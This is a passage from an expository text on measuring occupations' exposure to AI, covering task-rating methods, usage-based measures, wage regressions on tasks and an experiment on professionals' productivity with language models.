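In their analysis, Eloundou and her co-authors treated E3 as part of E2. They called the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary and set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates. The model they described could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Current systems have neither limit, so the ratings describe what AI could do in early 2023.

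The human raters were the authors and contractors who had experience reviewing the outputs of OpenAI's models. They mostly rated 2,087 general work activities, which the researchers then matched to tasks, and they usually didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. This caused some odd results, because an activity such as "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who cashes cheques in person, and an online merchant, who emails confirmations. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks and was given the occupation for each.

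The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 80.8 percent of the time on whether a task was E1. But each gave that label to only about 15 percent of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 E1 labels was only 0.22. They agreed more on whether a task was exposed at all, with a correlation of 0.65.

Human raters judged that a language model alone could halve the time for about 15 percent of tasks. Including the additional software raised this to 47 percent, or 56 percent on GPT-4's ratings. Counting E2 tasks as half exposed, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with more than half exposed. Exposure tended to be higher in better-paid occupations and those that relied on programming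 and writing, and lower in those that relied on science and critical thinking. Thirty-four occupations, including stonemasons and dishwashers, had no exposed tasks.

### From tasks to occupations

To turn the classes into numbers, researchers give task $i$ in occupation $k$ a score:

$$s_{k,i}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if E0}\\ \delta & \text{if E2 or E3}\\ 1 & \text{if E1}\end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the credit a task gets for a speedup that depends on extra software or on images. Eloundou and colleagues used ½ for their main results. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, then calculate the occupation's exposure as a time-weighted sum:

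$$e_k=\sum_i \omega_{k,i}\,s_{k,i}$$

where $\omega_{k,i}$ is the share of working time that goes to the task, and the shares add up to 1.

Take the analyst who spends 50 percent of the week drafting reports, 30 percent checking data and 20 percent meeting clients. Suppose drafting is E1, checking is E2 because the AI would need a link to the firm's databases, and meetings are E0. The analyst's exposure is

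$$e=0.5\times1+0.3\times\delta+0.2\times0=0.5+0.3\,\delta$$

The analyst's score is 0.50 if $\delta$ is 0, 0.65 if it is ½ and 0.80 if it is 1. Researchers often count the workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The analyst misses that cutoff only when $\delta$ is 0.

Halving the drafting time saves the analyst 25 percent of the week, which corresponds to a score of 0.50. Halving the checking time as well would save 40 percent, which corresponds to a score of 0.80. The score is therefore not the share of time saved. The score of 0.65 would be accurate for the analyst's week only if the software existed for half of the checking.

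The time shares matter too. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, and noticed that barbers came out as fairly exposed when tasks weren't weighted by importance. Mouchel and colleagues estimate the shares from O*NET surveys of how often workers do each task.

### Ratings and observed use

Ratings describe what AI could do, and people may not use it that way. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure based on what people use Claude for at work. The score for task $i$ is

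$$u_i=\mathbf{1}\{n_i\ge100\}\times\mathbf{1}\{s_i^{2023}\ge\tfrac12\}\times a_i$$

Each $\mathbf{1}\{\}$ equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. $n_i$ is the number of times the task appears in the sample of work-related usage, and $s_i^{2023}$ is its score from the 2023 ratings with $\delta$ at ½. The factor $a_i$ runs from ½, when people only use Claude as a helper, to 1, when they hand it the whole task. Anthropic then averages the scores across each occupation's tasks, weighting them by Claude's estimates of how long each task takes.

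Suppose a task appears in 300 conversations, and users hand it over entirely to the AI in 40 percent of them. It also appears in 100 requests from companies' own software, which Anthropic treats as automated. Then 220 of the 400 uses are automated, and the task's score is $½+½\times0.55=0.775$. But if the 2023 raters put the task in E0, its score is zero despite the 400 uses.

The usage measure therefore depends on the 2023 ratings, so a researcher who uses it to validate them is partly correlating the ratings with themselves. The measure will also show zero for a task that the raters ruled out in 2023, even if a newer model can do it.

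The filter removes little of the raw usage, though. Tasks rated E0 account for only 3 percent of it, even though GPT-4 put 44 percent of all tasks in that class. So the ratings did identify a large group of tasks for which people rarely use Claude. They are much worse at distinguishing which of the remaining tasks have recorded usage. Mouchel and colleagues compared tasks with and without recorded usage among 1,863 that pass the filter. When one task of each kind is picked at random, the 2023 rating is higher for the task with usage 54 percent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50 percent for guessing.

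Actual use also falls far short of the ratings. According to the 2023 ratings, language models could help with 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but by Anthropic's measure Claude covers 33 percent of them. Authorising drug refills is rated E1, yet Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal rules, missing software and the need for human checks can limit use. People may also use a different AI product.

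Claude's users are not representative of the workforce either. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations generate 32 percent of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but make up 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers generate 0.7 percent of conversations and make up 8.8 percent of employment. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not fix this. Yin and Ogut propose dividing an occupation's usage score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. This corrects for differences in how much each occupation uses Claude, but not for which tasks its workers bring to Claude.

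Another problem is that the software that matches conversations to tasks usually doesn't know the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", but O*NET lists that task only for occupations that together employ 2.4 percent of workers. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a legal document.

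Bick and colleagues avoided both problems by surveying US workers. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. Exposure ratings explained 7 to 44 percent of the variation in AI use across tasks and 5 to 53 percent across occupations, depending on the measure. Clerical work tended to have high exposure and relatively low use. The survey's task-level results correlated at less than 0.4 with each of the measures built from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot conversations, and those measures correlated no better with one another. Workers can't report AI use they don't notice, but the survey is still a better guide to adoption across the workforce than the conversation data because it includes people who don't use AI.

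### Re-rating the tasks in 2026

In November 2026, Mouchel and colleagues published new ratings of all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from six developers produced the ratings. The new instructions describe an AI system that can browse the web, carry out multi-step plans and use ordinary office software through the worker's account, but has no custom connection to the company's internal systems.

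The researchers varied two things. The first was context. Some ratings used only the task and occupation descriptions, while others added three things:

- up to five relevant passages from a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts
- six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often it requires face-to-face discussion
- an instruction to split the task into parts and base the rating on whichever part takes up most of the time.

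The researchers also combined the seven models in two ways. One was a plain average, and the other was a calibrated average, with weights chosen to bring it as close as possible to Anthropic's usage measure. Combined with the earlier choice, this gives four versions of the index, shown here with $\delta$ at ½.

| | Mean task score | Workers in occupations above 0.5 | Correlation with Claude usage | Exposure of top wage fifth ÷ bottom fifth |
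|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 ratings | 0.348 | 36.2 million (27.7%) | 0.640 | 2.8 |
| No context, plain average | 0.465 | 69.0 million (52.8%) | 0.602 | 2.9 |
| No context, calibrated | 0.377 | 49.9 million (38.2%) | 0.635 | 4.7 |
| Context, plain average | 0.311 | 39.0 million (29.9%) | 0.662 | 3.9 |
| Context, calibrated | 0.257 | 30.1 million (23.0%) | 0.686 | 4.9 |

The first row differs from the others in its models, its prompts and the AI system they describe, so comparisons with it can't separate the effects of these changes. Comparisons among the other four rows isolate the effects of context and calibration, because those rows share the same models and scale.

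Context mostly lowers the scores. With a plain average, it cuts the number of workers above the cutoff from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. It also brings occupations' scores closer to observed usage, but barely improves the ranking of individual tasks. The versions without context were better at separating physical tasks from non-physical ones.

Calibration lowers the scores further, partly because Claude usage is zero for 92 percent of the tasks, so the best fit gives the most weight to the model with the lowest ratings. That model, Qwen3, gets 51 percent of the weight, and two of the seven models get none.

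Both choices shift exposure towards better-paid work. Under the 2023 ratings, average exposure is 0.177 for the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 0.498 for the highest-paid fifth. Using context with a plain average changes these to 0.127 and 0.493, and adding calibration lowers them to 0.086 and 0.418. The gap in points hardly changes overall, but measured exposure falls by about half for the lowest-paid fifth and by only a sixth for the highest-paid.

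The effect is clearer in the share of workers with exposure above 0.5. Adding context and calibration lowers this share from 4.7 to 0.5 percent in the lowest-paid fifth and raises it from 34.2 to 38.4 percent in the highest-paid fifth. A retraining programme that used this cutoff would therefore direct more of its help to higher earners. Exposure falls from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters and rises from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals.

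The choice of $\delta$ affects the headcount even more. This table gives the number of workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| $\delta$ | 2023 ratings | Context, plain average | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions show more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings if only direct exposure counts, but far fewer if exposure through software counts in full. This is because the 2023 ratings put 41.4 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, while the new models, when given context, put 12 to 24 percent there. Six of the seven models also put more tasks in E1 than the 13.5 percent in the 2023 ratings.

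Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right value of $\delta$, because choosing it means deciding how much weight to give software that nobody has built yet. A government planning its education system for the next 20 years might reasonably choose a higher value than one helping workers whose jobs are changing now. A count of exposed workers means little unless readers know which $\delta$ was used to calculate it.

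### The case for using evidence

Giving models evidence is useful because their ratings differ a lot without it. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) had three frontier models rate the same tasks on the standard scale. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57 percent. Updating a model can change the scores as much as replacing it. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), the scores of two companies' current models had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between an older and a newer version of the same model was lower, at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova.

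Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that ratings used for policy should be based on outside evidence, include the reasoning behind them and be redone as AI changes. When they increased the randomness of the model's answers, more than 20 percent of the labels made without evidence changed, compared with less than 1.6 percent of those made with it. When the two methods gave different labels, human and AI judges preferred the one based on evidence in over 72 percent of cases.

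The greater stability doesn't show that the labels are right, since a model that reads the same five articles each time may repeat the same mistake. The judges' preferences also call for caution. For the November index, the researchers ran a similar comparison between their labels and the 2023 ones, but didn't count it as evidence because they had picked tasks where their own label had a visible advantage and the AI judges were using the same instructions as the AI raters.

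They have other reservations about the new index. The articles are in English, come mostly from business and technology outlets, and cover office work much more than physical work. A low score for a physical job may therefore mean only that nobody has written about AI doing it. The seven models are fairly small and may underestimate what larger systems can do. Nobody with experience in the occupations has checked the labels. The three kinds of context were provided together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

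The calibrated version also puts 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude usage in E0. Some of these ratings may be correct, because people can find AI useful for a task even if it doesn't halve the time. But the plain average with context puts about half as many of these tasks in E0, and the researchers recommend it for measuring what AI can do.

### Exposure scores in a regression

An O*NET task has the same exposure rating whoever does it and whether or not they use AI, so the rating is constant within each occupation-task pair. In a regression with an intercept for every pair, the fixed effects absorb the rating, just as they absorb the variable for agentic tasks. Such a regression therefore can't show whether more exposed tasks pay better or take longer.

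Rating the same task separately for each occupation doesn't help. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) does this for 44 tasks in 25 groups of UK occupations, and an intercept for each task-occupation pair would remove all the variation in its ratings. Additive intercepts for tasks and occupations would leave some of that variation.

The same problem arises for whole occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), for example, averages the task scores into one fixed number per occupation, which occupation intercepts would absorb. Employment studies avoid this by comparing how outcomes change over time in more and less exposed occupations. Another option is to use a score that changes as AI improves. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) rates every task at four stages of AI capability, so its scores can vary within a task.

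In an experiment, the researcher can multiply the score by access to AI, as with agentic tasks, to test whether AI saves more time on the tasks that raters considered exposed. This doesn't even require a value for $\delta$, because each class can have its own term:

$$y_i=\alpha_{c(i)}+\beta D_i+\theta_1\,(D_i\times E1_{c(i)})+\theta_2\,(D_i\times E2_{c(i)})+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $E1$ and $E2$ equal 1 for tasks in those classes and 0 otherwise. Suppose AI saves 2 minutes on E0 tasks, 12 on E1 tasks and 5 on E2 tasks. Then $\beta$ is −2, $\theta_1$ is −10 and $\theta_2$ is −3. Using the single score with $\delta$ at ½ would force $\theta_2$ to be half of $\theta_1$, but in this example it is 30 percent of $\theta_1$. That ratio would measure the extra help the AI in the experiment gives on E2 tasks relative to E1 tasks, but we couldn't use it to decide how much weight to give software that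 doesn't exist yet.

Outside experiments, AI use also varies a lot among workers doing the same task. Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70 percent of workers used generative AI. But these workers, or their employers, chose whether to use it, so users and non-users may differ in other ways.

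## Whether tasks have their own pay within an occupation

Researchers can reasonably read a cell's intercept as the baseline pay for a task in an experiment where they set a fixed payment for each task, but few employers pay that way. An analyst who drafts reports, checks data and meets clients earns a single wage, which nobody divides among the three tasks.

We can still ask what a little more drafting from this analyst would be worth. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) separates two cases, assuming that workers can freely shift effort between tasks. If firms can buy a task on its own, it has one market price across all workers and jobs. If the task is bundled with others in a job, it has only a "shadow price", the value of a little more of it, which varies with workers' relative skills. A bundled task therefore has no single baseline pay.

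### A survey of what workers do

O*NET can't show whether tasks affect pay within an occupation, because it describes everyone in the occupation in the same way. Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, instead used a survey that asked US workers about their own jobs. After dropping people without a job or with missing answers, among others, they had 1,333 workers in 241 detailed occupations. They built three scales:

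- Analytical work combines the length of the longest document a worker typically reads, how often they use high-school mathematics or above, how often they solve problems that take at least 30 minutes, and how much of the day they spend supervising.
- Routine work combines the share of the day spent on short, repetitive tasks with a lack of face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or trainees.
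- Manual work is the share of the day spent on physical tasks, such as standing, operating machinery or fixing things by hand.

Occupation explains about 53 percent of the variation in analytical work, 48 percent in routine work and 62 percent in manual work. The rest is variation among people in the same occupation, some of which is error in their answers. These figures probably overstate the role of occupation, since 241 occupations with so few people in each would explain about 18 percent of the variation even in random numbers.

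Some of the differences within occupations are systematic. Compared with similar workers in the same occupation, people who took the survey in Spanish scored 0.61 standard deviations lower on analytical work and 0.54 higher on routine work.

### How well tasks predict wages

Autor and Handel then regressed log hourly wages on the three scales. The table shows the change in log wages associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of work. The personal characteristics are education, experience, language, sex and race.

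| Included in the regression | Analytical | Routine | Manual | Variation in wages explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.19 | 30% |
| Tasks, personal characteristics | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.11 | 45% |
| Occupation fixed effects | | | | 61% |
| Tasks, occupation fixed effects | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 64% |
| All three | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.11 | 67% |

Adding occupation fixed effects cuts the analytical premium from about 20 percent to 7 percent, so most of it reflects which occupations people work in. The manual penalty shrinks much less. With occupation in the regression, the task scales explain only 3 percentage points more of the variation in wages, but they remain jointly highly significant. Because task differences within occupations predict wages, they aren't only noise in the answers.

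Workers' descriptions of their tasks could still reflect other differences between them, such as ability. A more able worker might earn more and also describe the same job as more analytical. Autor and Handel doubt that this is the main explanation, but they can't rule it out.

The survey also gives a reason to be careful with O*NET. In a regression that includes both sources, one standard deviation more manual work is associated with log wages 0.18 lower when manual work is measured by workers' own reports, but 0.11 higher when it is measured by O*NET's scale. The two scales are based on different questions and evidently measure different things.

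### Why a coefficient is not a price

Autor and Handel argue that the coefficient on a task can't be read as its market price, the way economists often read the coefficient on years of schooling as the market return to education. That reading of schooling relies on every employer having to pay the same price for skill, which holds if skill is a single thing and markets are competitive. They give two reasons why the reasoning fails for tasks. Workers can change their tasks by changing jobs, so the tasks they do partly reflect their own choices. Tasks also come in bundles: a flight attendant has to deal with passengers and do physical work, and can't sell the two to different employers.

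They therefore use a Roy model, in which people choose the occupation that pays best for their particular mix of skills. The log wage of worker $i$ in occupation $j$ is

$$\ln w_{ij}=a_j+\sum_k r_{jk}f_{ik}+u_i$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is how much of task $k$ worker $i$ can do in a given time, $r_{jk}$ is what occupation $j$ pays for it, $a_j$ is the occupation's intercept and $u_i$ is everything else about the worker. The return $r_{jk}$ varies by occupation because the same skill can be worth a lot in one job and nothing in another.

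In a simple example, a drafting job pays $10 an hour plus $4 for each point of drafting skill, and a reception job pays everyone $26 an hour. Six workers have skills of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The first three choose reception, where they earn more, and the others choose drafting, where they earn $30, $34 and $38. A regression of pay on drafting skill across all six workers gives $2 a point, with or without a separate intercept for each job, although drafting pays $4 a point and reception pays nothing extra for drafting skill.

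The coefficient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose every occupation rewards manual skill, but the ones that reward it most pay little for analytical skill. People who do a lot of manual work will then be concentrated in occupations with low returns to analytical work, and the estimated return to manual work may be negative even though the true return is positive in every occupation.

### Testing for self-selection

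If the drafting job had both the higher intercept and the higher return to skill, everyone would choose it over reception. For both jobs to have workers, each must be better for somebody. With many occupations and tasks, the model therefore predicts, without requiring data on anyone's skills, that the intercepts and the returns can't all rise together across occupations. At least one pair must covary negatively.

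To test this, Autor and Handel ran a separate wage regression in each of the 91 occupations with at least five workers, then compared the results across occupations. Three of the six relationships were negative, but only the one between returns to manual work and intercepts was clearly so (coefficient −0.72, standard error 0.24). The other three were positive, and two of those were statistically significant.

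This is weak evidence for the model, since one negative relationship is enough to pass the test. Autor and Handel calculate that at least one of six random coefficients would be significantly negative about 14 percent of the time. The inputs are also very noisy, because some of these regressions estimate four numbers from five people.

In their second test, Autor and Handel examined whether people sort into occupations that reward what they are good at. If they do, at least one kind of task should pay relatively better in occupations that use it heavily. This held for routine work. In an average occupation, workers who did one standard deviation more routine work had log wages 0.06 lower, but there was no such penalty in occupations that were on average one standard deviation more routine. The other two kinds of work showed no clear pattern. With controls for education and other personal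 characteristics, the routine result was about half as large and the three results were no longer jointly significant.

Neither test measures skill directly. The model concerns how much of a task a worker can do in an hour, while the survey mostly records how often the worker does it. Someone who lifts boxes all day may be no better at it than a colleague who lifts them for an hour a day.

The 2009 working paper described the prediction about returns as "strongly supported", but the published article claims only "qualified empirical support" for its two tests. The later wording fits the results better. *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries* (Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella, 2020) extended the analysis to 20 countries.

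### What a fixed effect leaves out

Average pay is $34 in the drafting job and $26 in reception. An intercept for each job absorbs this $8 gap, but the gap doesn't measure what a worker would gain by moving. A receptionist with a drafting skill of 2 would earn $18 in the drafting job. If all six people worked in drafting, their average pay would be $26, the same as in reception, so the whole gap comes from who chose which job.

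This doesn't spoil an experiment that randomly gives some people in a cell access to AI, because everyone in both groups had already chosen that profession. It does matter when AI changes who chooses the profession. Suppose AI makes drafting skill irrelevant and the drafting job now pays everyone $30. The three receptionists move to drafting and gain $4 each, while the two best drafters lose $4 and $8. Average pay in the drafting job falls by $4, even though the average across all six workers hasn't changed. The job's intercept can't correct for this because the job is done by a different group of people after the change.

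### When AI takes over part of a job

After power looms arrived, weavers kept working in large numbers but spent more of their time fixing mechanical problems and coordinating work across several looms. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model what such a shift does to the pay of individual workers. Their wage equation looks much like Autor and Handel's:

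$$\ln w_{ij}=\mu_j+\sum_k A_{jk}h_{ik}+\varepsilon_i$$

$A_{jk}$ is the share of working time that people in occupation $j$ spend on task $k$, $h_{ik}$ is the logarithm of worker $i$'s skill at it, $\mu_j$ is the occupation's intercept and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random shock. When machines take over task $k^*$, workers spread the freed time over their remaining tasks in proportion to the existing shares. The expected change in a worker's log wage in that occupation is

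$$\Delta\ln w_{ij}=\Delta\mu_j+A_{jk^*}\left(\sum_{k\ne k^*}A'_{jk}h_{ik}-h_{ik^*}\right)$$

where $A'_{jk}$ are the new time shares. The first term is the same for everyone in the occupation and contains the displacement and productivity effects. The second depends on whether the worker is better at the remaining tasks or at the automated one.

Two analysts each spend half their time drafting, as in the earlier example. One is a strong drafter and the other is better at everything else. The last three columns show $\sum_k A_{jk}h_{ik}$, the part of the log wage that comes from skills.

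| Analyst | Drafting skill | Checking and meeting skill | Before AI | AI does half the drafting | AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drafter | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weak drafter | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Two workers, one strong at drafting and one weak at it, start with the same job title, exposure and pay. If AI does half the drafting, the strong drafter's pay falls by about 10 percent and the weak drafter's rises by about 11 percent, before any change in the occupation's intercept.

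### Estimating skills that nobody observes

To apply this to real workers, Freund and Mann need to know how good each person is at each task, which no dataset records. They first grouped O*NET's task descriptions into 38 types that require similar skills. A language model then estimated how people in each occupation divide their time among these types. Its estimates correlated strongly with O*NET's importance ratings and with a German survey of workers' time. One type of task took up more than half the time in only two occupations, so nearly every job combines several types.

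They inferred the skills from the wages and job changes of 6,033 Americans between 1979 and 2018. Suppose software engineers only code, while economists code and write. A person's pay as an engineer reveals their coding skill, and their pay as an economist then reveals their writing skill. If the person only works as an economist, that choice suggests they weren't good enough at coding to earn more as an engineer. The researchers used maximum likelihood, which finds the distribution of skills that makes the observed wages and job choices most probable.

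In the 2025 version, AI fully automates one type of task, processing and analysing records. Average wages rise in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who worked in them beforehand lose on average. Both happen because the workforce changes. People who specialised in records leave for worse-paid jobs, while others stay and gain because they can spend more time on customers and coordination. People who had stayed out because they were weak at handling records now move in, and they gain the most.

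The 2025 model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. Freund and Mann's 2026 revision lets these prices adjust and automates part of many tasks at once. It bases the automated part of each task group on the share of its detailed tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated fully automatable. In the revised model, moderate exposure raises wages on average because workers can concentrate on what they do best, but high exposure lowers them because machines take over that work. This pattern disappears when the researchers hold the mix of tasks fixed.

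The biggest gains and losses occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose can't easily avoid the loss by changing jobs, because AI has also reduced what they could earn in the jobs they would likely move to. The return to social skills rises and the return to analytical skills falls, which helps low earners slightly more than high earners. Average changes across the wage distribution range from a loss of about 1 percent to a gain of about 3 percent, but some individuals gain or lose much more.

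These are projections of what would happen if AI automated those tasks. The model matches past data well on the size of each occupation (a correlation of 0.94) but only moderately on average wages by occupation (0.49). Differences between occupations account for 13 percent of the variation in wages in the model and 30 percent in the data, so the model may exaggerate how much pay depends on individual skills. The model also holds skills fixed, so a worker who is good at drafting can't respond by getting better at meeting clients.

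Freund and Mann also assume that the remaining tasks stay together in one job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) argues that whether they do depends on how strongly the tasks complement one another. If the analyst can answer clients' questions only after checking the data, the job will probably survive the loss of drafting. Otherwise, AI may leave a narrower job.

Pay may also depend on what people in other occupations do. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) finds that wages grew more slowly in occupations whose mix of tasks became less unusual. Changes in how unusual the mix is partly explain the link between changing tasks and wage growth, but the addition or removal of tasks alone does not. If AI removes the same drafting and record-keeping from many office jobs, the jobs could become more alike, which could hurt wages even for workers who are good at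 the remaining tasks.

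## An experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers

An experimenter who pays for tasks one at a time can give each task its own price. Merali did this in the 2025 experiment used earlier as an example of nine profession-task cells. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did one task from their own profession. Merali randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or to a control group without AI.

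Most participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They had to report a salary above $40,000 and at least a year's experience in their profession, and then pass a survey that tested their attention and competence. About 90 percent of applicants did not pass this screening. Of those who passed, 79 percent had at least three years' experience.

### The tasks and the pay

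| Profession | Agentic tasks | Non-agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants | Advise a textile firm on expanding to Greece, using two International Monetary Fund (IMF) reports | Plan how an investment firm should introduce AI; write a crisis memo for a skincare brand |
| Data analysts | Calculate from an IMF report how inflation and growth correlate across European countries | Analyse a test of four checkout-page designs; criticise a colleague's regression on sales partners |
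| Managers | Correct a junior analyst's faulty report on Greece and write feedback; plan improvements after losing a client, with a Gantt chart (a timeline of project steps) | Choose a steel supplier |

Three of the four agentic tasks consist largely of finding the right figures in long IMF documents, and the fourth requires a Gantt chart. In all four, the person carried out the steps while the AI answered questions in a chat window. Today "agentic" usually means that the AI carries out the steps itself.

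A task paid $15 if it received a grade of at least 2 out of 7, and another $15 if the grade was at least 5. The graders worked in the same field and had more than five years' experience. Someone who finished in 25 minutes earned $0.60 a minute without the bonus and $1.20 with it, so it was worth spending up to twice as long to reach a 5.

### Why each cell needs an intercept

The base payment is $15 for every task, so without the bonus, baseline earnings per minute differ between cells only because the tasks take different amounts of time. The tasks took between 20 and 60 minutes, so base pay ranged from $0.75 a minute for the shortest to $0.25 for the longest. Once the bonus is included, baseline earnings also depend on how hard it is to get a 5 on each task.

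Without the cell intercepts, chance differences in the mix of tasks would distort comparisons among the 13 models. The regressions on AI users include 316 submissions, or about 24 per model. With nine tasks, that is fewer than three people for each combination of model and task, so some models' users happened to get easier or harder tasks than others. If two of a model's 24 users got a 60-minute task instead of a 20-minute one, the model's average time would rise by more than three minutes, which is more than the roughly two minutes that Merali estimates a year of AI progress saves on a typical task.

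### The gains from having AI

Pooling all 13 models and using an intercept for each cell, Merali reports these results:

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute, without bonuses | $0.69 | $1.24 | $0.56 (81%) |
| Grade out of 7 | 3.32 | 3.91 | 0.60 (18%) |
| Total earnings per minute | $0.73 | $1.79 | $1.06 (146%) |

All three gains are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.001 or less. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if the true effect were zero. The percentages are less reliable than the gains themselves because the figures without AI are regression constants, which describe only the omitted cell.

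Merali attributes 53 percent of the gain in total earnings per minute to speed and 47 percent to quality. The speed share is the gain in base earnings, $0.56 a minute, divided by the total gain of $1.06, and the quality share is the remainder. But the remainder isn't all due to quality, because working faster also raises the bonus per minute. Someone who would have earned the $15 bonus anyway, and who finishes in 20 minutes instead of 30, goes from $0.50 to $0.75 a minute in bonus pay without doing better work. The split also depends on the size of the bonus, which Merali chose. With the same work and a $30 bonus, the total gain would have been about $1.56 a minute, and the speed share would have been 36 percent.

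AI helped much more with non-agentic tasks. To estimate the difference, Merali added the product of AI access and an indicator for agentic tasks.

| Outcome | Gain on non-agentic tasks | Gain on agentic tasks | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute, without bonuses | $0.83 | $0.18 | 0.050 |
| Grade out of 7 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Total earnings per minute | $1.58 | $0.34 | 0.043 |

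None of the gains on agentic tasks is statistically distinguishable from zero, but a substantial benefit is still possible. The 95 percent confidence interval for base earnings runs from a loss of about $0.32 a minute to a gain of about $0.67. The differences between the two types of task are only just significant for earnings and not significant for grades. Three of the four agentic tasks relied on IMF documents, so the result may mostly reflect how little a text chatbot helps people find figures in a long PDF.

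### Newer and larger models

Merali tested whether newer models help more by regressing the logarithm of task time on the model's release date, measured in months since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The coefficient is −0.0069 a month. Since $e^{-0.0069\times12}$ is about 0.92, a model released a year later is associated with an 8 percent reduction in task time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 15 percent.

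Merali set the release date to zero months for people without AI. The slope therefore combines how much newer models improve on older ones with how much any model improves on having none. If every model saved the same amount of time, the regression line would still slope downward, because everyone without AI is at its left end.

The reduction is 10.7 percent a year for non-agentic tasks and 4.8 percent for agentic ones, but the second figure isn't statistically significant. Merali takes this as a sign that progress is slower on agentic work, but with controls for participants' backgrounds, both reductions are about 10 percent.

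Newer models usually have more training compute, but they also benefit from better algorithms and data. To isolate the effect of compute, Merali compared only people who had AI and replaced the model's release date with the logarithm of its training compute. A tenfold increase in compute is associated with about 6 percent less time on a task (5.9 percent from the coefficient, although Merali also gives it as 6.3). This is about half the 12.3 percent reduction that Merali found with translators, and it is much less certain, with a p-value of 0.31 and a confidence interval from a 16 percent reduction to a 6 percent increase.

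Merali then used the two slopes to divide a year's progress between compute and algorithms. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so its contribution is

$$\log_{10}(6.2)\times0.0608\approx0.048$$

The total reduction in log time is $12\times0.0069\approx0.083$ a year. Subtracting the contribution of compute leaves 0.035 for algorithmic progress. Compute therefore accounts for 58 percent of the gains and algorithms for 42 percent, which matches the figures in Merali's discussion. The paper's abstract gives 56 and 44 percent.

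Neither version is reliable. The compute slope is so uncertain that compute could account for anything from none to all of the gains. The calculation also subtracts a slope estimated from AI users alone from one that includes the control group, so part of the estimated algorithmic progress may be the benefit of having any AI at all. Merali acknowledges that the compute estimate is imprecise, but the abstract gives the split without that warning. Merali also uses the 8 percent trend to project that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade.

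### People with AI and AI alone

Merali also had models do the five non-agentic tasks without a person. The experts graded 109 of these answers, from 11 models. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above 6, compared with 3.52 for people working without AI.

People who worked with AI averaged 4.34, and their grades didn't rise with larger models. Their slope was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.15. It differs from the slope for the models alone by about two and a half standard errors, which is probably not due to chance. People improved on the answers of the weaker models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone. But people using the strongest models scored about 4.3, when those models alone could have scored a 5 or 6.

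This is strange because a participant with one of the best models could have pasted in the instructions, submitted the answer unchanged and probably collected $30 within minutes. Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they could write, and that their edits bring better drafts down towards their own level. Participants may also have asked the model for help with only part of the task, or felt that they ought to write the answer themselves. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish these explanations.

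The finding matters for exposure ratings, which are based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes at equal quality. A person can still produce mediocre work with a model that is good enough to do the task well alone.

### What Merali registered

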